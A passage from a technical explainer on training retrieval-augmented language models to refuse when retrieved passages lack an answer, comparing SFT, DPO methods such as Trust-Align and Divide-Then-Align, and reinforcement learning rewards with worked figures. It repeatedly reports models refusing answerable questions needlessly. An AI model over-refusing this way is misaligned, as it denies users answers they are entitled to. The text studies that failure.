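| Questions that contradict common sense | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Questions about made-up concepts | 2.0% | 20.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Unanswerable part of SelfAware, a mixed test | 17.0% | 34.8% | 95.5% | 98.6% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they are weak evidence of how a model handles missing documents. One question, why mice can catch cats, has a false premise, so no knowledge base could answer it, and a model that refused every question would also score 100%.

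ParaRel is a set of simple, answerable factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. On 5,584 of these, LLaMA-7B trained with replacement gave about 2,117 correct answers and 346 wrong ones. The original model gave about 2,110 correct answers and 3,474 wrong ones, so the training removed nine-tenths of the errors and barely changed the number of correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, produced about 3,558 correct answers. Replacement discards the correct answers to questions the original model got wrong, so the model can't learn from them.

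On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same method made LLaMA-7B refuse more than 90% of 2,439 questions. The number of correct answers fell from about 653 to 108. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the original model scored 26.8% and guessing among four options would score 25%.

Testing the model without passages gives the wrong labels for a retrieval system. R-Tuning would assign refusals to questions answerable only from the passages and keep the answers to those answerable only from the model's memory. Under the documents-only standard, both labels should be reversed. These two groups make up 45% of the questions in the TriviaQA count for Llama 3 8B.

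### Labelling by what the passages hold

The other way to label training examples is to make the target a refusal whenever the passages lack the answer. These labels don't depend on the model, so developers can reuse them for other models. But this method requires passages that lack the answer, and the easiest way to get them is to pair questions with passages at random.

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested what a model learns from random passages. They fine-tuned T5-XL, an older Google model, on questions from Google searches. They paired some questions with a passage that answered them, and others with a random passage and the target output "unanswerable".

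The researchers then had ChatGPT write two harder kinds of test passage. For the question of who plays King Joffrey, one passage praises the actor's performance in *Game of Thrones* without naming him. The other describes Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, walking through Dublin and painting, but does not mention the role. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Training data | Random passage | Passage related to the question | Passage mentioning the answer |
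|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained on random passages had probably learned to refuse when the passage was off topic. This shortcut works in training, but search results are usually on topic. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely match their passages, so a model trained on them has to learn another way to decide when to refuse. The method it learned also worked on ChatGPT's passages, which it had not seen in training.

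The near-perfect scores call for some caution because ChatGPT's passages were only one or two sentences long, and their vague style may have made them easy to recognize. The study also reports no refusal rate for answerable questions, so the gain may have come with over-refusal. SQuAD 2.0 remains difficult for newer models. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on it with a more elaborate method, using a strong and a weak teacher model, and reported correct refusal rates of 71.6% and 73.0%.

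Models also refuse correctly less often when given passages from real search methods than when given random ones, though the difference is smaller. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, asked general-purpose models about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, after replacing the passage that held the answer. The models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the replacements were random, 74.0% when a keyword search chose them, and 76.8% when a vector search did.

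A more controlled experiment varied only the passages used in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained classifiers to predict from a language model's internal state whether a passage answers a question. The unanswerable training examples kept their on-topic passages in one version and had blank passages in the other.

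They then tested both versions on SQuAD 2.0 questions with their passages included. With a Qwen model, the classifier trained on real passages scored an answerable question above an unanswerable one 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the one trained on blanks. Moving the threshold can't close this gap because it doesn't reorder the scores. The classifiers don't write refusals, but the result supports training on the kind of passage a system will encounter in use. Training on hard passages can also improve answers. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on deliberately distracting passages raised answering accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with conventional training data.

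Hard negatives also carry a risk, because a passage that ranks high in a search may contain the answer without being marked as the source, as Kochergin and Konovalov found. Labelling such cases as refusals would teach the model to over-refuse. Franzone and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding every passage from the same part of the law book as the removed passage, but this probably also excludes some of the hardest negatives.

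### How many refusals to include

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to a banking chatbot that more than 40 financial institutions now use. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on 98,648 examples, at a cost of about $1,800. Of these, 17,795 are refusal examples built from real banking conversations, in which the passages are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question.

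The researchers tried ratios of refusals to other examples from 10% to 30% and judged 22% the best. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions it could have answered. At the 22% ratio, refusals make up 18% of all examples. Training has two stages, and all the refusals come in the second, where they make up 46% of the data.

Of 258 banking questions, the original Gemma refused 4.3%, FinRAG-12B refused 12.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 20.2%. The F1 score for answerable questions, which combines the accuracy of the answers with the share of questions answered, fell slightly after refusal training, from 0.964 for Gemma to 0.936 for FinRAG-12B. GPT-4.1 scored 0.900.

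Unlike these figures, a comparison of training methods shows whether the model refused the right questions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Training data | Refusals | Correct refusals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal banking data only | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| All data at once | 120 | 47 | 73 |
| External data first, then internal | 34 | 19 | 15 |

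The model trained on all the data at once made 47 correct refusals, so at least 47 of the questions must have been unanswerable. The model trained in stages made only 19 correct refusals, which is at most about 40% of the unanswerable questions, and nearly half of its refusals were needless. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructs the model to say "I don't know" only if none of the sources are relevant, whereas the sources in the refusal examples are relevant but insufficient.

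At a large US credit union, FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of sampled customer queries without human help, compared with 77.4% for the previous model. The two models were entirely different, so the gain can't be attributed to refusal training.

A similar share of refusals had the opposite effect in an experiment by Joren and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue and, separately, on 2,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions also need several facts. In one version, all targets were correct answers. In two others, they changed 400 targets to "I don't know", choosing them at random in one and only from examples with insufficient context in the other.

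| Mistral 7B on MuSiQue | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| All targets are answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 20% refusals, chosen at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient context only | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Even with refusals in the training data, the fine-tuned model refused less often than it had before any fine-tuning, and the result on HotpotQA was similar. Training on answers seems to have erased the model's existing tendency to refuse, and 400 refusals were too few to restore it.

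The labels were also inconsistent. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA examples had sufficient context, which left roughly 1,120 without it. Even when the researchers chose refusals only from these, about 720 still had an answer as their target, so the model saw more examples of answering from insufficient context than of refusing. Joren and colleagues then kept the version of the model that gave the most correct answers, which may have reduced refusals further. A share of refusal examples that works in one project is therefore a poor guide to another, unless the labels are equally consistent.

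### Answering, asking or refusing

Sometimes the user can supply what the passages lack. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The retrieved rule requires two years of service, but the employee hasn't mentioned that they have worked for only fourteen months. A model fine-tuned only on answers and refusals can only answer too soon or refuse, when it should ask how long the employee has worked there.

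PassiveQA trains a model to choose between answering, asking a clarifying question and refusing. Baidya fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 9,000 examples, of which about 30% call for an answer, 38% for a clarifying question and 32% for a refusal. The model is given facts extracted from the documents and stored in a knowledge graph, along with a list of missing facts needed to answer the user's question. It writes a short chain of reasoning and a decision, and a separate prompt then produces the response.

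The trained model correctly refused 58.1% of the questions that called for refusal. The best version without fine-tuning refused 13.3%, though on a different test. According to the abstract, training also reduced the hallucination rate to 33.8%, but in the results that figure is for a version without fine-tuning. The F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it chooses an action with how often it chooses that action when it should, was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for refusing and 32.6% for asking. Accuracy was 78.4% on single questions but 25.6% in longer conversations, partly because the 512-token limit cut off earlier turns.

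Even these results are probably too favorable, because the inputs contain clues to the correct action. For most of the data, GPT-4o mini wrote the list of missing facts, following a rule that the list be empty whenever the correct action was to answer. A deployed system would have to find the missing facts without knowing the correct action.

Hard negatives also remained a problem. When asked for Iceland's GDP, the model found facts about Iceland's location and its nickname, "land of fire and ice", and treated the question as answerable, so the next step produced a made-up figure.

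### What imitation cannot teach

SFT rewards a model for matching the target response and treats all others alike. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a 60% probability. The loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "I don't know" or to a false statement about mortgage charges, although the false statement could do far more harm. Developers can add refusal examples or give them more weight, but this only makes refusal more or less common overall. Training a model to treat one wrong response as worse than another requires a method that compares responses.

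Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a partial remedy that accepts either the correct answer or a refusal as the target, whichever already has the higher probability under the model. On ParaRel subjects absent from the training data, the share of questions LLaMA-13B answered rose from 30.2% to 55.8%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 60.4%. The training loss still doesn't weigh wrong answers against needless refusals, and it treats a needless refusal as equal to a correct answer.

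Refusal labels can also become outdated, even during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well and then tested it on MMLU. The model improved on 69% of the questions where it had originally given the correct answer a probability below 50%. If the target for such a question is "I don't know", training teaches the model to refuse a question it is becoming able to answer.

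The researchers also found that very similar questions often receive opposite labels. They blame both problems for over-refusal, and report that labelling by correctness reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. Their method, CRaFT, starts with a trial round of fine-tuning and discards refusal examples on which the model improves. It then selects the remaining questions on which the model's answers are least certain.

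Replacing the generator makes labels outdated in the same way. In the TriviaQA count, training Llama 3 8B on labels made for Llama 2 7B under the combined-knowledge standard would teach it to refuse at least 612 questions it could answer.

Refusal labels stay correct for longer when they are based on the passages supplied with the question. If the bank later publishes its early repayment charge, the refusal example in the first table will still be correct, because its sources don't give the charge. An "I don't know" label on the same question without sources would become wrong.

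Trained refusal can still work less well on new subjects. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but their evidence is modest. On a dataset not used in training, the score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones rose from 75.7% to 80.4% for the largest model, and by only about one point for LLaMA-7B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained refusal transfers poorly between subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken it. A bank that adds insurance documents would need to test refusal again on insurance questions.

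## Training on pairs of better and worse responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A DPO pair therefore includes a response to avoid, while an SFT example includes only a response to imitate. Developers can use a needless refusal as the worse response in some pairs and an unsupported answer in others. The table shows pairs of both kinds for the invented bank chatbot.

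| Part | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customers who repay a fixed-rate mortgage in its first three years pay a charge of 1% of the outstanding balance. | The bank offers fixed-rate mortgages with terms of 10 to 30 years. |
| Question | What does it cost to pay off my fixed-rate mortgage after two years? | What does it cost to pay off my fixed-rate mortgage after two years? |
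| Better response | It costs 1% of the outstanding balance (Source 1). | I don't know. |
| Worse response | I don't know. | It costs 2% of the outstanding balance (Source 1). |

### How DPO compares two responses

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best model under this penalty always satisfies

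reward = β × log(P ÷ P_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where P is the probability the trained model gives to a response and P_ref is the probability the original model gave it. Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when developers compare them. The language model's own probabilities then do the work of the reward model, and training only has to minimize

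loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) ÷ P_ref(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P_ref(worse))])

The loss has four ingredients:

- **P(better) and P(worse)** are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two complete responses.
- **P_ref** is the corresponding probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, usually after a round of SFT. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), its presence in the formula replaces the explicit penalty for drifting.
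- **β** is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here the result is the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the better response.

Suppose the reference model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and the invented 2% charge a probability of 20%. Training starts with the model identical to the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Later the refusal has risen eightfold to 40%, and the invented charge has fallen to a quarter of its original probability, 5%. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the invented charge's is now 32 times what it was. With β at 0.5, the number inside σ is 0.5 × log 32, or 1.73, and the loss is 0.16. With β at 0.1, the loss would still be 0.53, so training would keep raising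 that ratio.

The size of each push depends on how badly the model orders the pair. In the example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.15 after the change. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so training can lower it while making the model less likely to refuse. If "I don't know" fell from 5% to 2.5% and the invented charge fell from 20% to 0.3%, the loss would be the same 0.16. The lost probability would go to some other response, perhaps a different invented charge. A pair also records which response is better but not by how much, so an answer with one unnecessary citation and an answer with an invented charge can count equally as the worse response.

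### Trust-Align: pairs for the documents-only standard

Song and colleagues applied DPO to the documents-only standard in a method called Trust-Align, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They built the pairs in six steps:

1. **Questions.** They took about 10,000 questions from three datasets: 3,000 from ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need several short answers, 3,000 from QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, and 4,000 from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations on the website Reddit. A language model rated groups of questions by how hard they were to answer without extra information, and the researchers favored the harder groups.
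2. **Documents.** A search returned 100 passages for each question. The researchers kept five that together covered the reference answer as well as all 100 did.
3. **Labels.** They split each reference answer into claims and labelled a question answerable if its documents entail at least one.
4. **Combinations.** They mixed passages that support different claims with passages that support none, which produced about 70,000 sets of a question and documents. For the unanswerable sets, they chose passages that resemble the supporting ones but entail no claim, so these sets contain hard negatives.
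5. **Better responses.** For answerable sets, GPT-4 combined the supported claims into an answer, and a program added citations to as few documents as possible. For unanswerable sets, the better response is a fixed apology that the search results do not contain an answer.
6. **Worse responses.** They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original datasets and ran it on all 70,000 sets. About 41,000 of its responses contained an error. They ranked these by severity and kept the worst half, which left 19,000 pairs.

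Searching for the answer's words is not enough to produce the labels in step 3. For example, the correct answer to a question about how many state parks Virginia has is 38. A retrieved passage contains that number, but only because 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail run through the area. Song and colleagues therefore confirm each word match with a model trained to judge whether one text entails another. On their ASQA test set of 948 questions, this check raised the number of unanswerable questions from 169 to 338. However, the check runs only after a word match, so a passage that gives the answer in different words can still count as lacking it.

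The worse responses cover five types of error, and one response can contain several of the last three.

| Error | Responses |
|---|---|
| Answering when the documents do not support an answer | 13,067 |
| Refusing when the documents support an answer | 8,786 |
| Missing or inaccurate claims | 14,783 |
| Unnecessary citations | 12,656 |
| Citations that do not support the statement | 9,592 |

The severity score gives a needless refusal and an unsupported answer the same weight, 0.50. Every unsupported answer gets this weight, whether it is a harmless slip or a dangerous invention, so the worst ones can't be identified from the ranking. If the researchers kept half of these responses, a refusal is the preferred response in about a third of the final pairs.

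### Trust-Score

To measure the results, Song and colleagues defined Trust-Score as the average of three parts. Each part uses F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

- **Grounded refusal** is the average of an F1 score for answering the answerable questions and an F1 score for refusing the unanswerable ones.
- **Answer correctness** measures how many of the claims supported by the documents appear in the answer. A correct claim that the documents do not support earns nothing.
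- **Grounded citation** measures whether the cited documents support each statement and whether each citation is needed.

The refusal part of the score gives some credit to a model that never refuses. The ASQA test set has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions. If a model answers all 948, 610 of its answers go to answerable questions, so its precision is 64.35%. Its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of 78.31 for answering. Its F1 score for refusing is 0, so the refusal part, which averages the two, is 39.15.

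A model that refuses everything scores 26.28 on the same questions. On ELI5, where only 207 of 1,000 questions are answerable, a model that answers everything scores 17.15 and one that refuses everything scores 44.23. A refusal score therefore means little without these two baselines for the same dataset.

### What Trust-Align changed

Song and colleagues trained nine small models, which newer models have since surpassed, but the comparison of training methods is still useful. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ASQA. The untrained model's prompt included two example answers and an instruction to refuse if the documents were insufficient.

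| Training | Questions answered | Refusal | Correctness | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48% | 28.58 | 3.01 | 86.50 | 39.36 |
| SFT on the better responses | 68.99% | 66.06 | 52.35 | 80.95 | 66.45 |
| DPO without unanswerable questions | 100% | 39.15 | 56.54 | 81.39 | 59.03 |
| DPO with all pairs | 56.43% | 65.49 | 53.94 | 88.26 | 69.23 |

The untrained model refused almost every question when the prompt included the instruction to refuse, and answered 89.66% of the questions when it did not. Training produced a response rate between these extremes and closer to the 64% of questions that were answerable.

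A model trained on DPO data without the unanswerable questions never refused. It scored 39.15 on refusal, exactly the score of a model that answers everything. Including those questions raised Trust-Score by 10.2 points. Better refusal added 8.8 points and better citations added 2.3, while lower correctness subtracted 0.9.

The advantage of DPO over SFT has a different source. It amounts to 2.8 points of Trust-Score, and citations account for 2.4 of them. On refusal, DPO scored slightly lower than SFT. Converting the percentages to questions shows why:

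| Training | Correct refusals (of 338) | Needless refusals (of 610) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the better responses | 173 | 121 |
| DPO with all pairs | 219 | 194 |

DPO made 46 more correct refusals than SFT, but 73 more needless ones. Its over-refusal rate was 32%, against 20% for SFT. Across the nine models and three datasets, DPO had a higher Trust-Score than SFT in 26 of 27 comparisons and better citations in 25, but a better refusal score in only 17. These results give only a weak reason to prefer DPO for a developer who cares about refusal and not citations.

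The type of error in the worse responses also seems to matter less than one might expect. With Llama 2 7B, the ASQA refusal score fell by 2.8 points when the pairs aimed at refusal errors were left out, by 2.4 without those aimed at inaccurate answers, and by 2.2 without those aimed at citations. More pairs did not always help either. Training Llama 3 8B on only the most severe quarter of the faulty responses raised Trust-Score from 54.95 to 57.73 on QAMPARI and left it almost unchanged on ASQA.

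The trained models also refused on ExpertQA, whose specialist questions were absent from the training data. Llama 3 8B reached a refusal score of 67.07, compared with 52.91 for GPT-4 with a prompt that allowed refusal. But Llama answered only 16.4% of the questions when 31.4% were answerable, so it must have refused at least 48% of the answerable ones. Its refusal score can still be high because two-thirds of the questions called for a refusal.

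### Fine-tuning that always demands an answer

Trust-Align trains a model not to rely on its own memory, while retrieval-augmented fine-tuning methods train it to handle bad passages. These methods use a mixture of useful and useless passages, always with the correct answer as the training target. The model learns to extract the answer when the passages contain it and to ignore the passages when they don't. Ret-Robust, for example, gives each training question its top search result, a low-ranked one or a random one, with equal probability. RAAT concentrates training on whichever kind of misleading passage the model currently handles worst.

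Sun and colleagues object that this training requires an answer even when neither the passages nor the model's memory contains it. The model can then lower its loss only by guessing, and it may keep guessing in use. In their tests, models trained with RAAT or Ret-Robust refused none of the unanswerable questions, even when the prompt included an example of a refusal. With ChatQA, a method that also trains the model for conversation, the refusal rate was 10.2%.

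These figures show that retrieval-augmented fine-tuning doesn't teach models to refuse. They leave open whether it destroys an existing ability to refuse, because the original Llama models also refused none of the questions. RAAT did improve answers, raising the share of answerable questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly from 64.1% to 70.2%.

### Divide-Then-Align: pairs for the combined-knowledge standard

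Divide-Then-Align, which Sun and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2025, uses DPO to add refusal to a model that has already had retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. The method follows the combined-knowledge standard and begins by sorting the training questions into the four knowledge states.

The researchers count a question as known only if all ten responses they sample without passages are correct. Even a question the model answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown, and if the passages also lack the answer, a refusal is labeled the better response in the training data. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain the answer. Its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators in 93 of 100 cases, while searching the passages for the words of the answer matched in only 76.

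Each knowledge state then gets its own pairs:

| Knowledge state | Better response | Worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Known-gold (model and passages) | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Known-noisy (model only) | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer given with the passages |
| Unknown-gold (passages only) | Correct answer | Refusal; wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them |
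| Unknown-noisy (neither) | Refusal | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; correct answer |

The model itself produced the wrong answers, so the pairs target mistakes it actually makes. In the known-noisy state, the model knows the correct answer but answers wrongly when given the passages because a text misleads it. In the unknown-gold state, the model answers wrongly without the passages, and it should learn to follow the passages instead of what it incorrectly remembers.

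In the last row, even the correct answer counts as a worse response. Sun and colleagues reason that rewarding an unsupported correct answer would encourage speculation. They therefore rank a refusal above a lucky guess, although a test of correctness alone would score the guess higher.

The training loss combines DPO with two other terms. The researchers saw that DPO mainly lowered the probability of the worse responses, as in the example above where both probabilities fell, so they added the ordinary SFT loss on the better response. The third term trains the model to predict which of the four states a question is in.

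### What Divide-Then-Align gained and lost

The main test used 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after RAAT. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by a few. About 1,974 of the questions were answerable by the combined-knowledge standard.

| Training after RAAT | Correct answers | Other answers | Correct refusals | Needless refusals |
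|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,386 | 1,614 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on the better responses | 738 | 330 | 828 | 1,104 |
| SFT, with three examples in the prompt | 1,246 | 898 | 545 | 311 |
| Divide-Then-Align | 1,257 | 663 | 667 | 413 |
| Divide-Then-Align without the SFT term | 1,078 | 1,875 | 36 | 11 |

"Other answers" are wrong answers and any lucky correct answers to unanswerable questions. Divide-Then-Align removed 951 of them but also lost 129 correct answers, so it is the better choice unless losing a correct answer is more than about seven times as bad as giving an "other" answer. It correctly refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and needlessly refused 21% of the answerable ones.

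Sun and colleagues report accuracy as correct answers plus correct refusals, divided by all questions. By that measure, Divide-Then-Align raised Llama 2 7B from 46.2% to 64.1% and brought Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B to similar levels. All the gain comes from correct refusals, since the number of correct answers fell.

SFT on the same data made the model far too cautious, with 1,104 needless refusals. Adding three examples to the prompt, two of an answer and one of a refusal, fixed most of this problem. The model then gave almost as many correct answers as Divide-Then-Align and made fewer needless refusals, but it also gave 235 more answers that were not correct. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit with a simple SFT setup, as long as the training data are sorted into the four states.

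With DPO alone, without the SFT term, the model almost never refused and gave fewer correct answers than before training. This fits the weakness of a loss that depends only on relative change. Removing the term for predicting the knowledge state lowered accuracy by only one point.

Removing parts of the data had clearer effects:

- Without the unknown-noisy pairs, the model never refused.
- Without the known-noisy pairs, it became more cautious. The share of known-noisy questions it answered correctly fell from 68.9% to 47.9%.
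- Without any of the model's own wrong answers among the worse responses, the correct refusal rate fell from 65.0% to 38.5%. The model then mostly refused only when it should, with 80.6% of its refusals correct compared with 61.7%.

The wrong answers are important for teaching the model when to refuse, but they also make it refuse more of the questions it could answer.

Sun and colleagues found that refusal improved as unknown-noisy questions grew from 10% to 70% of the training questions, and worsened beyond that. The best share of refusals was therefore much higher than the 22% chosen for the banking chatbot FinRAG-12B. Every answerable question in their data contributes a pair that penalizes refusing, which may be why training on so many refusals did not make the model refuse too often. As with Trust-Align, more data did not always help. Performance was good with 5,000 pairs and declined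 with 10,000.

The method also improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, from 46.8% for the RAAT model to 56.6%. The gain again came from refusal, while the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 72.6% to 59.1%. The best result was on ConFiQA, where some passages contain deliberately false statements. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 81.2%, but the researchers trained the model on 4,500 examples from the same dataset, so it may have learned to recognize how the dataset's makers write false passages.

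Shin and colleagues keep the four states and their pairs but see two weaknesses in this kind of training. The model may memorize the circumstances that led to refusal in the training data, and then fail on new kinds of question. The pairs also do not distinguish weak passages from strong passages that contradict the model's internal knowledge. Either can lower the model's confidence, but it should refuse only when the passages are weak.

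Shin and colleagues' method, ERA, adds estimates of how much evidence the model has for each option, one with the passages and one without them. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between belief in the options and leftover uncertainty. Uncertainty is high when both estimates have little evidence, and a separate conflict score is high when they strongly favor different options. ERA uses the conflict score to adjust how strongly DPO trains on a pair. Shin and colleagues report that ERA balanced answering and refusing better than the methods they compared it with, including on questions about Wikipedia events chosen to test whether refusal carries over to new material.

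### When the model knows and the passages do not

Trust-Align and Divide-Then-Align train the model to behave the same way in three of the four knowledge states, but in opposite ways on known-noisy questions. The table shows this difference for the earlier question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, which the model can answer from memory but the retrieved passages don't cover.

| Method | Better response | Worse response |
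|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align | Refusal | Wilhelm Röntgen |
| Divide-Then-Align | Wilhelm Röntgen | Refusal, or a wrong name taken from the passages |

If the two datasets were combined and a model trained equally on both pairs, with the same wording for the refusal, the pairs would cancel each other out rather than produce a compromise. The combined DPO loss would be lowest when the model's preference between the two responses matched the reference model's.

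Sun and colleagues also tested Divide-Then-Align with documents-only labels. The model correctly answered 43.4% of the known-noisy questions, compared with 68.9% under the original labels. This drop is a loss under the combined-knowledge standard but an improvement under the documents-only standard. The improvement is only partial, because the model still answered many of these questions from memory after being trained to refuse them.

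Changing the labels also affected questions that both standards label the same way. The share of unknown-gold questions answered correctly fell from 52.8% to 41.7%, although both sets of labels treat answering as the right response. The documents-only labels turn known-noisy questions into more refusal examples, which may have made the model more likely to refuse in general. Its correct refusal rate rose from 65.0% to 77.3%.

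The standards also differ in how much work they require. Song and colleagues could train all nine models on one set of pairs, whereas Divide-Then-Align has to test what each new model knows before it can build the pairs. A bank or hospital that must be able to trace every answer to a document would also have reason to prefer Trust-Align's labels, even though the model would then withhold some correct answers.

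The share of known-noisy questions depends on the model. Across the three test sets that Sun and colleagues sorted, it was 7% for Llama 2 7B and 13% for the larger Llama 2 13B, which had memorized more of the answers.

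## Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct refusal

SFT and DPO train a model on responses that developers collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on responses it writes during training. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a checker gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. Developers don't need to supply a target response, but they must set the rewards for a correct answer, a refusal and an error.

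A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the bank chatbot's sources don't give the early repayment charge, and it writes eight responses: two refusals and six invented charges. If a refusal earns 0 and an error earns −1, the average reward is −0.75. Each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 and each invented charge has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes refusal more likely. If refusals also earn −1, all eight responses have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

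Now suppose the sources do give the charge, and the model writes four correct answers worth 1 each, two wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is 0.25, which is more than a refusal earns, so training makes refusals less likely. With these rewards, training favors refusal whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group.

### What a wrong answer must cost

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and an error −c, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is above 0, the reward for refusing, only if

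p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The table applies the rule to an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Penalty for an error (c) | Answering pays above | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Refuse |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that refusing is never the best response when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Because wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected score than a refusal. This is also true with retrieval, because the grader rewards guessing when the search fails. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

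They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule in reverse. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it refuses.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how different rewards affect a retrieval system. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of questions with retrieved web pages. A correct answer earned 1 and an error −1, while the reward for refusing varied. If refusing earns r and an error earns −c (here c = 1), answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above (r + c)/(1 + c). The table lists the resulting thresholds.

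| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Rewarding only correctness produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated refusal. Raising the reward for refusing from −1 to 0 halved the errors and reduced correct answers by only 3.7 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, more than the 3.6-point reduction in errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for refusing can reduce errors without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

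This reward follows the combined-knowledge standard, since a correct answer earns 1 whether it comes from the web pages or from memory. It needs reference answers but no labels showing which questions are answerable. Wei and colleagues tried adding such labels. They marked questions the model had failed 256 times before training and rewarded refusals on them. The share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points, which they attribute to the labels becoming outdated during training.

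The same measure was only 6.8 points after ordinary DPO. Repeating DPO with newly written responses raised it to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Learning from new responses therefore seems to help, although repeated DPO was unstable.

Training for correctness can also eliminate refusals when a model answers without retrieved passages. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the test problems that lacked necessary information. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those, Llama refused 75% of the unanswerable test problems. Its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose from 1% to 70%, while its accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by up to four points. The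 smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 1% of the unanswerable problems.

### GRACE: judging the evidence first

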